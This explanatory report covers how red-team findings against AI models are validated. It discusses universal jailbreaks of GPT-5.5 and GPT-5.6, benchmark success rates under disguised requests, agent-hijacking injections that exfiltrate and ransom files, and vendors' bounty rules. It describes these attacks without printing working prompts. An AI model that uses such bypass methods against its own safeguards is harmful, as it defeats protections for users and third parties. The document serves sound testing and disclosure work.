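StrongREJECT was designed in 2024 in response to jailbreaks that avoided a refusal but produced little of use. In 2025, Nikolić and colleagues measured a related effect, the "jailbreak tax", which is the accuracy a model loses when it answers through a jailbreak. They used harmless tasks with known solutions because harmful answers are hard to grade. Accuracy on mathematics fell by up to 92%.

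That figure is the worst case, and the size of the tax depends on the attack and the model. CodeChameleon, for example, makes the model solve a decoding puzzle before it can answer. Liu and colleagues found that weaker models struggled with this, but a more capable model may manage both the decoding and the answer.

The tax doesn't seem to apply to some recent attacks. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found jailbreaks for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before its release in 2026. *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, a summary of OpenAI's system card by the security vendor Penligent, reports that these jailbreaks appeared to preserve the model's performance on public tests of offensive hacking skill. This evidence is second-hand and cautiously worded, but it is enough to make it unsafe to assume that jailbroken answers will be poor.

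Testers can measure how much a particular jailbreak reduces the model's accuracy by asking harmless questions with known answers, from the same field as the harmful request, with and without the jailbreak. If accuracy doesn't drop, they have no reason to expect the harmful answers to be worse than the model's usual work.

### The same request with and without an attack

The MLCommons benchmark of October 2026 breaks its results down by type of harm. Maple and colleagues sent each of eight models 24 plain requests in each of 11 categories of harm, then sent the same requests in disguise. They call the increase in unsafe answers the resilience gap. Overall it was 7.57 percentage points, but the categories differed widely:

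| Category | Unsafe, plain request | Unsafe, under attack | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 1.56% | 16.67% | 15.11 |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 3.65% | 17.85% | 14.20 |
| Child sexual exploitation | 5.21% | 14.78% | 9.57 |
| Hate | 17.71% | 21.79% | 4.08 |
| Sexual content | 20.31% | 17.67% | −2.64 |

The attacks made the most difference in the categories where models were most likely to refuse a plain request. These include some of the most serious categories, so the overall gap understates the danger of the attacks. The baselines are rough, however, because each comes from 192 answers (24 requests to eight models). The 3.65% for weapons is seven unsafe answers, and the 1.56% for violent crimes is three.

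Role-play and template attacks were the most effective type, producing unsafe answers 35.7% of the time, while attacks using encoding and unusual characters were among those that stayed below 15%. Three of the five larger models gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than without it. These models may have detected the jailbreaks. Less reassuringly, Maple and colleagues can't rule out that the models failed to interpret the disguised requests, or that the automatic judge failed to decode the models' answers.

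The judge in this benchmark gives most answers two scores from 0 to 2, one for treating the harmful act as acceptable and one for helping someone carry it out. A 2 on either score makes the answer "unsafe", so text that endorses violence without explaining anything can count. The 17.85% for weapons therefore can't be read as the rate of usable weapons instructions.

The score for practical help covers the comparison with a search engine, since background or widely available information gets a 1 and specific, actionable help gets a 2. But the judge bases this score on an assessment of the text. A stronger test would be to give one group of people the bypassed model and another group only the web, then compare how well they do on a safe stand-in for the harmful task.

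Specialists' assessments are a more practical substitute. Biologists who examined GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of that model, judged that it gave experts meaningful help on tasks with both peaceful and harmful uses, though it still needed human judgement. According to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, when the safeguards around the model were off, it occasionally included potentially hazardous information, such as an analysis of the pandemic potential of different viral mutations. This suggests what a bypass of those safeguards could give an attacker, but doesn't show how much the attacker could do with it.

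### Comparing success rates

Even studies that define success in the same way may not be comparable. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that success rates support a comparison only if they estimate quantities that it makes sense to compare, and do so accurately.

An earlier study they examine breaks the first condition. It claimed that an attack that changes a model's word-choice settings succeeded 89% of the time, compared with 31% for an older attack. The researchers generated one answer per request for the older attack. For the new one they generated 392 (eight under each of 49 settings), used a scoring program to pick the most promising, and counted a success if that answer qualified.

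If a single attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *K* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*

A request that works 1% of the time has about a 98% chance (1 − 0.99³⁹²) of working at least once in 392 independent attempts.

Chouldechova and colleagues also tested repetition without a jailbreak. They sent 160 undisguised requests from another study to a Llama 2 model 50 times each, with settings that made its output very random. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer counted as a success. That is close to the result for the best of the 17 jailbreaks in the original study, which reached 88% on the same model with about the same number of attempts. The comparison is rough because the judges weren't identical.

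Counting repeated attempts is legitimate because real attackers can also retry. But a fair comparison gives both attacks the same number of attempts, and an attacker who collects 392 answers still has to recognise the good one.

Another flaw was that some of the 160 requests were not clearly harmful, though all were supposed to be. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues found that answering one of the ten requests in the political category would clearly break OpenAI's policy, answering two clearly would not, and the other seven were borderline. A high success rate on such requests may mean only that the model answered harmless questions.

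Judges can also make equally vulnerable models look different. Suppose two models each give 100 answers, 50 of which are real successes, and the judge is right about 80 of each model's answers. Its mistakes can still point in different directions:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Real successes | 50 | 50 |
| Real successes that the judge recognises | 38 | 45 |
| Failures that it counts as successes | 8 | 15 |
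| Reported success rate | 46% | 60% |

The two reported rates are from Chouldechova and colleagues, and the counts follow from them. In general,

reported rate = *t* × true rate + *f* × (1 − true rate)

where *t* is the share of real successes that the judge recognises and *f* the share of failures that it wrongly counts.

In calibration tests, the MLCommons benchmark's judge missed 16.4% of unsafe answers and wrongly flagged 37.9% of safe ones. According to the formula, at those error rates it would flag 37.9% of answers even if the models never gave an unsafe one, yet it flagged only 18.65% under attack. The error rates therefore can't hold for the benchmark as a whole. Perhaps the 859 calibration answers, which came from only 15 requests, were harder to judge than the rest.

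This matters for the resilience gap too. Maple and colleagues say that answers to disguised requests are harder to judge. Suppose the judge wrongly flags 3% of safe answers to plain requests and 11% of safe answers to disguised ones. A gap of about seven points would then appear even if the models gave no more unsafe answers to disguised requests. People could check a random sample of each model's answers to both kinds of request to show how much of the gap is real.

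### Universal jailbreaks

One harmful answer is rarely enough to complete a serious project, which raises many questions. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his team's tests with leading AI companies, Davies defines a universal jailbreak as one that bypasses safeguards and lets users carry out harmful processes requiring many interactions with the model. He contrasts it with getting a model to say "something toxic" once.

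Differences in a bypass's success rate compound when an attacker needs many answers. Suppose the attacker needs 20 answers and has one try at each. A bypass that works half the time has about a one-in-a-million chance of getting all 20, while one that works 95% of the time has a 36% chance. With five tries at each question, the weaker bypass has a 53% chance. Blocking accounts after repeated attempts is therefore an important defense, and a universal jailbreak that needs few attempts is a serious finding.

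Similarly, OpenAI argues in its GPT-5.6 system card that severe harm requires a chain of successful steps, so safeguards can stop an attacker who has completed one of them. The company used more than 700,000 hours of computing, measured in A100-class chips, to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. That is about 80 years on a single chip, which suggests the company was concerned about more than rude answers. Anthropic has offered bounties specifically for universal jailbreaks.

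A tester should check whether a jailbreak is universal by trying it on requests that weren't used to develop it. If it works on all 30 requests in a test set, its failure rate on similar requests is probably below 10%, because a jailbreak that failed 10% of the time would work on all 30 only about 4% of the time. The tester should also include tasks with many steps and check that the answers are correct.

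The Decoder reports that AISI researchers testing GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, took six hours to develop a jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied, including tasks in which the model acted as an agent over several steps. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* repeats AISI's caution that its separate tests of hacking ability don't necessarily reflect what ordinary users can access. The jailbreak is relevant to what those users can access because it defeated the safeguards meant for public use.

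AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 in every round of testing before launch, some within hours, according to Penligent's summary of the system card. The jailbreaks supported long tasks such as finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits for them. AISI lists no post about these tests on its blog, so the account comes from OpenAI, whose safeguards failed. OpenAI had little reason to exaggerate the failure, but an independent report could show how many requests AISI used and how it checked the answers.

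The existence of a bypass no longer distinguishes one product from another. According to UKTN's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ but still ‘vulnerable’, report finds* (2025), AISI found in December 2025 that every system it had tested could be bypassed in some way, although the level of protection varied between companies. The time and skill needed to find a universal jailbreak are therefore more informative. A jailbreak that takes an expert six hours to find may be out of reach of a casual user but not of a criminal group, and once somebody publishes the method, others can use it without having to find it themselves.

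A fix needs the same testing as the original finding. OpenAI says it reproduced and mitigated the attacks reported on GPT-5.6, but blocking known attacks doesn't show that AISI would need longer to find a new one. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI made several changes after AISI's report, but AISI couldn't verify the final version because of a configuration problem.

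## What steps turn a suspicious answer into a proven finding?

Validating a finding starts when a tester first sees a suspicious answer and ends with verifying the fix. AISI couldn't complete that last check for OpenAI's final fix for GPT-5.5. The order of the checks matters because a tester who measures how often a chatbot prints a secret before checking whether the secret is real may spend days counting made-up ones.

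| Step | Evidence it leaves | Result that stops the finding |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Save the whole exchange and its conditions | Full transcript, time, account, product, model version and settings | The tester's own messages or files contained the data |
| 2. Write a claim that a test could show to be false | A dated sentence saying who can get what from which system, and what counts as success | No result could count against the claim |
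| 3. Test authenticity | A match with a real or planted record, and a control run without it | The data match no record, and the logs show no source |
| 4. Test entitlement | The access settings, and the product's refusal of a direct request | The recipient already had permission to see the record |
| 5. Repeat in fresh sessions | The number of attempts and successes, with every output | Without a confirmed record, a different answer each time. With one, a low rate affects only severity |
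| 6. Show a realistic attacker's path and the harm | The access, effort and cost required, and what the attacker gains | The attack requires access that already includes the data |
| 7. Have someone else reproduce it | A second set of outputs and logs | Enough attempts on the same version all fail |
| 8. Retest after the fix | The same test on the repaired version | The record still appears, so the report stays open |

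In an invented example, a clinic has a booking assistant on its public website. A tester with the clinic's permission asks the assistant, without signing in, who is coming tomorrow. It prints what look like five patient records, each with a name, date of birth and appointment time.

### Before repeating the test

The tester saves the conversation from its first message, because a cropped screenshot can't show whether the tester typed the five names earlier. The tester also records the time, the web page, any uploaded files and whatever the product shows about its model and settings, such as temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are. Outsiders often can't see the model version, but the operator can look it up from the exact time.

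Operators often don't get these details. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and consulted 49 experts. Developers told them that to fix a flaw they need to know the model, its version, the reporter's location and the channel the reporter used to access the model. Most of the forms have a field only for the model's name or leave the rest to a free-text box. A developer may offer one model through its own website, its programming interface and other companies' products, so engineers who know only the model's name may investigate the wrong system.

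Next, the tester writes down a testable claim, such as "a visitor who hasn't signed in can get another patient's booking record from the assistant." "The assistant leaks patient data" is too vague, because almost any odd answer seems to support it. The tester also decides in advance what will count as success, since it is tempting to accept weaker evidence afterwards. For example, a clinic with thousands of patients may well have a John Smith, so a John Smith invented by the assistant could be mistaken for leaked data.

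Repeating the request on the live website could expose more real patients' data each time it worked. The clinic therefore sets up a copy with the same model, instructions and permissions, but 40 fictional patients in the database. One of them, the canary, has a reference code of 12 random letters and digits. The test succeeds if this code appears in the visitor's chat.

HackerOne's *AI Bug Bounty*, a guide for companies that pay outsiders to find flaws, recommends this kind of test environment. It also advises companies to hold back non-critical updates during testing. If the clinic changed the model halfway through, the first ten sessions and the last ten would test different systems.

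### Two possible outcomes

The tester sends the same request to the copy 20 times. Each attempt has to be a new conversation with any memory feature off, because a model can repeat names from earlier in a chat.

Suppose the result is 20 unrelated lists. None of the 100 names belongs to a fictional patient, and the log shows no database search. Some assistants receive the day's appointments along with their instructions and can name patients without searching, so the clinic also checks the full text that its software passed to the model. It finds no patient data there. The clinic then looks for the original five people in its real register and finds none of them. The assistant made them up, and the disclosure claim fails at step 3.

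The unrelated lists alone would not have shown that the assistant invented the patients, because picking five real patients at random from a register of thousands would also produce a different list each time. The logs and the comparison with the database rule out that the patients were real.

The tester can still tell the clinic that its assistant invents patients, since a receptionist might act on the false information. A company would probably reject this as a security report, because HackerOne gives harmless hallucinations as an example of what companies should exclude. The tester also hasn't shown that the assistant can never leak. A leak that occurs in 2% of sessions has about a 67% chance of not appearing in 20 sessions, so if the assistant has access to every patient's record, the clinic should restrict that access anyway.

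Suppose instead that the planted patient's code appears in 12 of the 20 sessions. Each time, the log shows that the assistant searched the appointments without limiting the search to one patient. The tester removes the planted record and runs 20 more sessions, and the code never appears. The same kinds of authenticity check work for system prompts and training data. A short version of the two-account test is enough to check entitlement. The booking page blocks a visitor who asks directly for the planted patient's appointment.

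The code appeared in 12 sessions and not in the other eight, but one confirmed appearance would have been enough to prove the disclosure. The clinic can use the success rate to estimate how much effort an attacker would need, which affects the finding's severity.

The clinic still needs to check the original five names. An assistant that can access real records can also make up names, so the clinic might find that three of the five belong to patients and two are made up.

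The wording of the answers is a poor guide to whether the sessions agree. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, gave six models 19 tasks involving tools such as email and calendars, and ran each task ten times per model. Fewer than 5% of the final answers matched exactly, even when the models used the same tools in the same order. The sequence of tools had an average similarity of 0.87 between runs, on a scale from 0 to 1, while the details the models passed to the tools scored 0.69.

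Variation in those details didn't predict failure in Yagubyan's tasks, but it could be decisive at a clinic, where one of the details may be the patient's number. The log should therefore record that the assistant searched and exactly what it searched for.

### How much 20 sessions can show

Twelve successes in 20 is 60%, but another 20 sessions might easily give nine or 15. A 95% confidence interval gives a range of underlying rates that are compatible with the result. The method behind it should produce a range containing the true rate in about 95% of repeated experiments. The usual textbook formula is

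observed rate ± 1.96 × √(observed rate × (1 − observed rate) ÷ number of attempts)

This formula is unreliable for small samples. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated tests with known success rates. With 100 attempts, the formula's 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. If every attempt fails, the formula gives an interval of zero width, which wrongly implies certainty that the attack never works.

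Bowyer and colleagues recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, and *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) also chooses Wilson for yes-or-no results. The Wilson method considers every possible true rate and keeps those that would plausibly produce the observed result. To judge what is plausible, it uses the amount of random variation expected at each possible rate, whereas the textbook formula uses only the variation expected at the observed rate. With p̂ as the observed rate, n as the number of attempts and z = 1.96, the limits are

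(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

For 12 successes in 20, this is (0.6 + 0.096 ± 0.235) ÷ 1.192, or about 39% to 78%.

| Successes | Textbook interval | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 20 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 16% |
| 1 of 20 | −5% to 15% | 1% to 24% |
| 12 of 20 | 39% to 81% | 39% to 78% |
| 15 of 20 | 56% to 94% | 53% to 89% |
| 8 of 10 | 55% to 105% | 49% to 94% |

Both calculations assume that the sessions are independent and have the same underlying success rate. If the tester had used four wordings five times each, one wording might account for most of the successes. Bowyer and colleagues found that the textbook approach also fails on small sets of grouped questions, even with the standard correction for groups. The tester should give a separate count for each wording.

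The clinic has little reason to narrow the interval further. Its booking page is public and new sessions are free, so an attacker can keep trying. Even at a 39% success rate, an attacker who tried five times would have about a 92% chance of succeeding at least once.

### OpenAI's 50% rule

Some vendors set a minimum success rate. OpenAI (2026) opened a public Safety Bug Bounty on 25 March. One category covers prompt injections that hijack a user's agent (an assistant that can act on the user's behalf) and make it do something harmful or leak the user's information. Behaviour reported in this category "must be reproducible at least 50% of the time". According to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*, the programme pays up to $7,500 for severe, consistently reproducible problems reported with a recommended fix.

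The clinic's leak wouldn't fall under this rule even if OpenAI ran the assistant, because the visitor asks for the data directly and no outside text hijacks the assistant. Reports of access beyond a user's permissions go to OpenAI's separate security bounty.

The announcement doesn't say how many attempts a tester must make. Eight successes in ten don't quite exclude a true success rate of 50%, because the Wilson interval runs from 49% to 94%. An attack that works exactly half the time would succeed at least eight times in ten about 5.5% of the time (56 ÷ 1,024). The textbook interval would exclude 50%, but it also extends to an impossible 105%, which is a good reason not to trust it. With the Wilson method, nine successes in ten or 15 in 20 would exclude 50%.

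If an attack works 60% of the time, a reviewer who tries it ten times has about a 17% chance of seeing fewer than five successes, and may reject a valid report as a result. Sending the outputs and logs from every session gives the reviewer other evidence to examine.

Requiring a minimum success rate makes sense for triage. If an attack works 50% of the time, a reviewer who tries it five times has about a 97% chance of seeing it work at least once. If it works 2% of the time, that chance is about 10%, and the reviewer would need 149 attempts to raise it to 95%. A minimum rate also discourages people from submitting a single strange answer.

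An attacker who can retry can succeed with an attack that works far less than half the time. If each attempt has a 2% chance of working, the chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts works is about 87% (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰).

If the attack travels by email and needs no click, an attacker could send it to 10,000 people and expect about 200 victims. That is far worse than an attack that works 60% of the time but takes a day to prepare for each person, yet only the slower attack would pass the 50% rule.

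The 87% figure depends on the attempts being independent. In *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, tested repeated attempts on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. Attacks with five different goals succeeded 57% of the time on average with one attempt and 80% with 25. With an independent 57% chance per attempt, almost every attack would have succeeded within 25 attempts. Repetition helped the attacker less than that, evidently because some situations blocked the same attack again and again.

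The five goals also differed greatly in the harm they would do. One was to send a harmless email, while another was to email the user's five largest files to a stranger, delete them and demand a ransom. CAISI says data theft deserves serious attention despite its low success rate, and recommends looking at each goal's success rate as well as the average.

A low success rate may also mean only that nobody has improved the attack yet. The strongest attack in CAISI's original test set hijacked the model 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK's AISI then developed attacks specifically for that model, and the best one succeeded 81% of the time on tasks they hadn't used to develop it. These figures are averages over many tasks, whereas OpenAI's rule concerns one reported behaviour. Still, they suggest that a vendor should hesitate to close a report just because the first version of an attack is unreliable.

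The 50% rule is a reasonable way to decide which reports to reproduce first or pay for, but a bad test of whether a flaw exists. OpenAI could keep it and make an exception for attacks that expose private data and take little effort to repeat, if the tester supplies a canary or logs. The programme allows case-by-case rewards outside its listed categories, but the announcement doesn't specify whether a hijack that works less than half the time could qualify.

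### Showing harm with as little access as possible

Someone attacking the clinic needs only the web address and one question. The answer reveals that a named person is a patient there, which could itself be sensitive at a fertility or addiction clinic. A caller who knew the patient's date of birth and appointment time could also pose convincingly as the clinic's receptionist and ask for payment.

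The clinic has to confirm that the live site has the same permissions as the copy. If the leak depended on a setting that exists only in the copy, an attacker couldn't exploit it on the live site. The finding would also fail if only receptionists could reach the assistant, since they are already allowed to see the whole schedule.

One planted record is enough to show any of this, so the tester doesn't have to collect real patients' details. Some systems have no planted record, so the tester needs another harmless way to prove access to them.

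Researchers at the security company Hacktron faced this problem on 25 July 2026, when they took over several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts. *Hacking OpenAI* (rootxharsh, s1r1us and iamnoooob, 2026) explains that the attack began at OpenAI's community forum, which runs on software called Discourse. The forum's server used an image-reading library that lacked a security fix, which let the researchers run their own code on the server. People sign in to the forum with their OpenAI accounts, and a flaw in the sign-on system let the researchers move from the forum into those accounts.

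One employee's account gave rootxharsh and colleagues access to OpenAI's private code through Codex, the company's programming assistant. They used it to open pull request 1186742 in OpenAI's main code repository, proposing a code change that would take effect only if somebody approved it. They say they chose this method to avoid learning anything sensitive and, according to Tom's Hardware's *Hackers breach OpenAI using Claude tools*, that they neither studied nor downloaded the source code.

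The attackers exploited flaws in conventional software and sign-on, and did not jailbreak ChatGPT or Codex. Codex did what it would have done for the employee. The attackers used Anthropic's Claude to find and exploit the image flaw. Tom's Hardware reports that this was an authorised version of Claude with fewer restrictions on security work.

The pull request is good evidence because OpenAI could look it up in its own records. A screenshot of code could have been faked, and a copy of the code would have exposed what the researchers were trying not to read. OpenAI also confirmed a fix about 14 hours after the first report and later paid $6,500. The pull request proves that the researchers could act as an employee in that repository. They say they could "theoretically" have reached Slack and email too, but the pull request is not evidence for that.

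They might have been able to prove the flaw with less access. According to their timeline, they first submitted a report between 08:00 and 10:00 UTC, entered the employees' accounts between 13:30 and 15:30, and then stopped. They could have demonstrated the takeover by signing in to the forum with their own ChatGPT account. That wouldn't have proven the much more serious claim that the flaw gave access to OpenAI's private code, but OpenAI could have investigated that itself once it had the report.

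OpenAI said that its bounty programme explicitly excluded testing of the forum, and that it had paid only for the flaw on its own side. A tester who reads nothing sensitive can still break the rules on where to test. OpenAI's newer safety bounty requires researchers to use their own test accounts as victims, according to ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse*.

The clinic's nearest equivalent to the pull request would be a clearly marked test appointment. Even that might take a slot from a patient, so reading a planted record is the better proof.

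### A second tester

A colleague who had no part in the discovery now uses another computer to follow the written instructions. The clinic plants a new record whose code neither tester knows. The colleague runs ten sessions, and the new code appears in seven of them.

If it had appeared in none of the ten attempts, the testers would first have checked whether the clinic had changed the system in the meantime. If the system was the same and the underlying rate was 39%, the low end of the first tester's interval, ten failures in a row would happen only about 0.7% of the time. The first result would then need another explanation, such as a difference in the wording.

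The instructions should therefore include the exact request. If they say only "Ask about tomorrow's patients", the second tester has to invent a request, and a failure to reproduce the result might be due to the new wording. Yagubyan found that the details models passed to their tools were less consistent for ambiguous tasks (0.52) than for well-specified ones (0.72).

### Two reports of the same finding

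A tester who wants attention might write this:

> We found a critical breach of the clinic's AI. We jailbroke the booking assistant, hacked the patient database and extracted confidential medical records. The exploit is reliable and puts every patient at risk. A screenshot is attached.

An exact report of the same finding is longer:

> A visitor who has not signed in can obtain another patient's booking record from the booking assistant. The tester used assistant version 3.2 with default settings on 14 September 2026, from 10:00 to 12:30 UTC, through the web page of the clinic's test copy, which held 40 fictional patients. The clinic says that the copy's model, instructions and permissions match the live site's. In 20 fresh sessions, the same request returned a planted patient's name, date of birth, appointment time and random code 12 times (60%, 95% Wilson interval 39% to 78%). With the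 record removed, the code appeared in 0 of 20 sessions. The booking page refuses a direct request for the same record. For each success, the log shows a search of the appointments that was not limited to one patient. A second tester obtained a new planted record in 7 of 10 sessions. On the live site, one answer named five people, and the clinic says that three are patients. The tester made no further requests there and has deleted the names. The clinic has not yet searched its logs for earlier use of this flaw. The request involved no jailbreak or injected instructions, and the test covered appointments but not medical notes. The tester suggests letting the assistant retrieve only the signed-in patient's appointments. The tester has not published the finding and will agree a publication date with the clinic.

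The first report describes a jailbreak that didn't happen and medical records that the tester never saw. "Reliable" could mean anything from 39% upwards, and the test doesn't support "every patient", although a search with no limits does suggest that other patients were at risk. The report correctly calls this a breach, but its screenshot doesn't show that. The clinic checked the five names, so it knows that real people's details reached a stranger.

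The exact report is less dramatic, but the clinic would find it much harder to dismiss as a hallucination, and its engineers would know where to look. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024) proposes that reporters state whether an error is a one-off or systematic, with the option to attach sample inputs and outputs. Here the tester would attach all 20 outputs, including the eight failures, and the logs showing the same kind of search behind each success.

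The sentence about publication is there because recipients told Longpre and colleagues that this information is critical for setting priorities. Only two of the forms they surveyed, CERT/CC's and Google's, include a question about it.

### After the fix

A report doesn't protect the patients until the clinic repairs the system. In June 2026, OpenAI similarly listed developing and testing a patch among the steps that make a vulnerability report valuable, according to ITPro's *OpenAI expands 'Daybreak' cyber program*.

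The clinic changes the database permissions so that the assistant can retrieve only the signed-in patient's appointments. The tester plants another record, repeats the original request in 20 sessions and then tries other wordings. The tester also signs in as the planted patient and asks for that patient's appointment to check that the search still works.

Suppose the code appears in none of the 20 sessions. If the attack still worked 39% of the time, this result would occur about once in 20,000 such tests, so the repair has clearly had an effect. But it may not have closed the leak completely, because the Wilson interval for 0 of 20 extends to 16%.

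The log can provide stronger evidence than more sessions would. If the database refuses every search for another patient's record, including those the tester sends directly rather than through the model, the protection doesn't depend on how the request is worded. Adding an instruction to keep patients' details private would not give that protection, as Tenable's travel agent showed. The clinic should also avoid changing the model and the permissions at the same time, because a clean result might then come from the new model and disappear with the next update.

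## How do vendors and vulnerability bodies classify the two kinds of finding?

Google and OpenAI pay for disclosures of protected data but exclude jailbreaks from their public bounties. One reason is that developers have no fix for a jailbreak comparable to changing one database permission, which could close the clinic's leak.

Vendors set out their rules in severity classifications, which rank flaws so that staff know which to fix first, and in bug bounty scopes, which list what the vendor will pay outsiders to report. A report can fall outside a bounty's scope and still describe a real flaw.

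Microsoft's *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* (2023) announced a classification specifically for AI. In the current version, Microsoft rates an injection that steals another user's data as critical if it requires no action from the victim, and as important if the victim has to click. An injection that only changes what the model writes gets no severity rating, and Microsoft assesses harmful content separately. Under its *Copilot Bounty Program*, Microsoft pays $100 to $30,000 for flaws in the consumer version of Copilot.

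Google published criteria for AI reports in 2023. In October 2025 it opened a dedicated reward programme (SecurityWeek, *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*). OpenAI has separate bounties for security and safety. Anthropic has a bounty for universal jailbreaks, according to a study of vendors' policies by Piao, Li and Woods (2025), *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*. Mozilla's bounty programme 0DIN pays for flaws in many companies' models, and its *Program Scope* lists the prices.

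| Rules | Content bypass | Disclosure of data | System prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, severity classification (current) | In or out of scope, with no severity rating | Another user's data: critical without a click, important with one | Not a vulnerability |
| Microsoft, Copilot bounty (revised October 2026) | No bounty | Up to $12,000 for information disclosure | No bounty |
| Google, criteria of 2023 | Out of scope in the user's own session | Sensitive, non-public training data in scope | In scope only if it contains sensitive information |
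| Google, reward programme of October 2025 (SecurityWeek) | Out of scope | Up to $15,000 for sensitive data | – |
| OpenAI, safety bounty (March 2026) | Out of scope, apart from private campaigns | Injections that leak a user's data in scope; access beyond a user's permissions goes to the security bounty | – |
| Anthropic, jailbreak bounty (2025, in Piao and colleagues) | Universal jailbreaks in scope | – | – |
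| 0DIN, prices for models (current) | $500 to $1,000 | $15,000 for a model's weights | $100, but not available for any listed model |

A dash marks a point that the source doesn't cover.

According to SecurityWeek, Google's newer programme excludes prompt injections. But the programme pays up to $20,000 for attacks that change a victim's account or data, and attackers can use prompt injection to do that. Google therefore pays for the result of an attack, and a tester who reports only the injection may get nothing.

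0DIN pays at least 15 times as much for a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, as for a jailbreak. Microsoft rates stealing a confidential model as critical, but reconstructing highly confidential records from its training data as only important, a lower severity. These ratings seem to protect the company's property better than the people in its data. One argument for Microsoft's ranking is that a thief who has the weights can remove the safeguards and search for memorised records for as long as they like.

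The Copilot bounty also pays more for careful validation. A complete report of a critical information disclosure earns up to $12,000, and an incomplete one up to $1,200.

### Why vendors exclude jailbreaks

Piao and colleagues quote two of Google's reasons for rejecting jailbreak reports: a jailbreak only "impacts a user's own session", and "fully mitigating [it] may be completely infeasible". OpenAI has similarly argued that model security issues "are not standalone vulnerabilities that can be fixed directly".

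A disclosure usually has a victim and an owner who can fix something specific, such as a missing permission check, then repeat the attack to confirm that it fails. After a jailbreak, the developer can train the model to refuse that request, but a reworded version may still work. A company that paid for every jailbreak could keep paying indefinitely for variations on one weakness.

The argument that a bypass affects only the user's own session is convincing for a rude poem, but not for help with a biological weapon, which could harm people outside the session. Vendors partly accept this. OpenAI runs private campaigns in which invited researchers look for biological-risk content, and Microsoft investigates chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear content if it reveals information that isn't readily available to the public. Google and OpenAI also exclude answers that anyone could find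 online.

The difficulty of a complete fix is a good reason not to pay for every jailbreak, but it doesn't justify ignoring one that reliably gets past every safeguard. Prompt injection has no complete fix either, since models still can't reliably separate instructions from data, yet vendors accept reports of injections that steal data. Microsoft repaired EchoLeak within months of the report without solving the general problem. Developers can also improve the filters around a model when somebody finds a universal jailbreak, and Piao and colleagues say that the prospect of better safeguards led Anthropic to expand its bounty.

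Microsoft tells researchers to report vulnerabilities in OpenAI's models directly to OpenAI, whose public safety bounty excludes jailbreaks. A tester who bypasses Copilot's restrictions through a weakness in the underlying model may therefore receive no bounty from either company, even if the report is valid. Microsoft does accept reports of harmful content, under the heading "AI derived harm", but pays no bounty for them.

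### How sure must the attacker be?

Some attacks infer data from a model's behaviour. In membership inference, for example, an attacker guesses a record and uses the model's outputs to judge whether it was in the training data. Microsoft counts such attacks as vulnerabilities only if the attacker can reach "a sufficient level of confidence or accuracy", but it gives no threshold.

Suppose a hospital has trained a model on patients' records, and an attacker thinks there is a 1% chance that a particular person was among them. The attacker's test flags 60% of the people who were in the data. If it wrongly flags a share *f* of everyone else, the chance that a flagged person really was in the data is

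(0.6 × 0.01) ÷ (0.6 × 0.01 + *f* × 0.99)

A positive result raises the attacker's confidence from 1% to only 1.2% if *f* is 50%, but to about 98% if *f* is 0.01%. The attacker learns much about the patient only in the second case. The eight membership tests that Luo and colleagues tried scored close to chance, so they would probably fail Microsoft's condition.

The condition refers to the attacker's confidence, which can be much lower than the tester's. The researchers in the Enron experiments could pick out the genuine phone numbers because they had the list. An attacker without the list, choosing from one model's output, would have had about a 1.6% chance (15 in 939) of picking a confirmed number.

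But an attacker may be able to check the candidates. Someone with 60 possible passwords, one of them genuine, can try them all if the login page allows it. A fair reading of Microsoft's condition would include any checks that a realistic attacker could make with little effort.

In Microsoft's example of training-data reconstruction, the attacker also couldn't have produced the copy without access to the model. Working out a colleague's email address from the company's usual format would not qualify. Microsoft then rates the finding by the type of data, as important for confidential records, moderate for general data and low for public data. The Harry Potter passages in the book studies would rate low, while Google's 2023 criteria would exclude them.

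### The policies of 264 vendors

Piao and colleagues, at the University of Edinburgh, examined how many vendors have written rules for AI flaws. They studied 264 companies, after removing duplicates, from nine AI product categories compiled by the market research company Gartner. They looked for each company's reporting policy on bug bounty platforms, in search results, on its website and in security.txt files, a standard place to post security contacts.

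The researchers found that 168 companies had a way to report a vulnerability and 96 (36%) did not. Only 48 companies (18%) mentioned AI flaws. The researchers divided the AI-related text into 422 passages and sorted them by subject. Two researchers independently sorted 100 of the passages and reached an agreement score of 0.816, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

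| Flaw named in the policies | Times in scope | Times out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized data access | 9 | 0 |
| Authorization failures | 8 | 0 |
| Model extraction | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

Only three of the 11 mentions of jailbreaking put it in scope, and at least 253 of the 264 companies stated no position on it. Companies whose policies don't mention AI vulnerabilities may still fix them. Cursor, which makes a programming assistant, has no such mention in its policy but has patched a flaw that let an attacker run code through a prompt injection.

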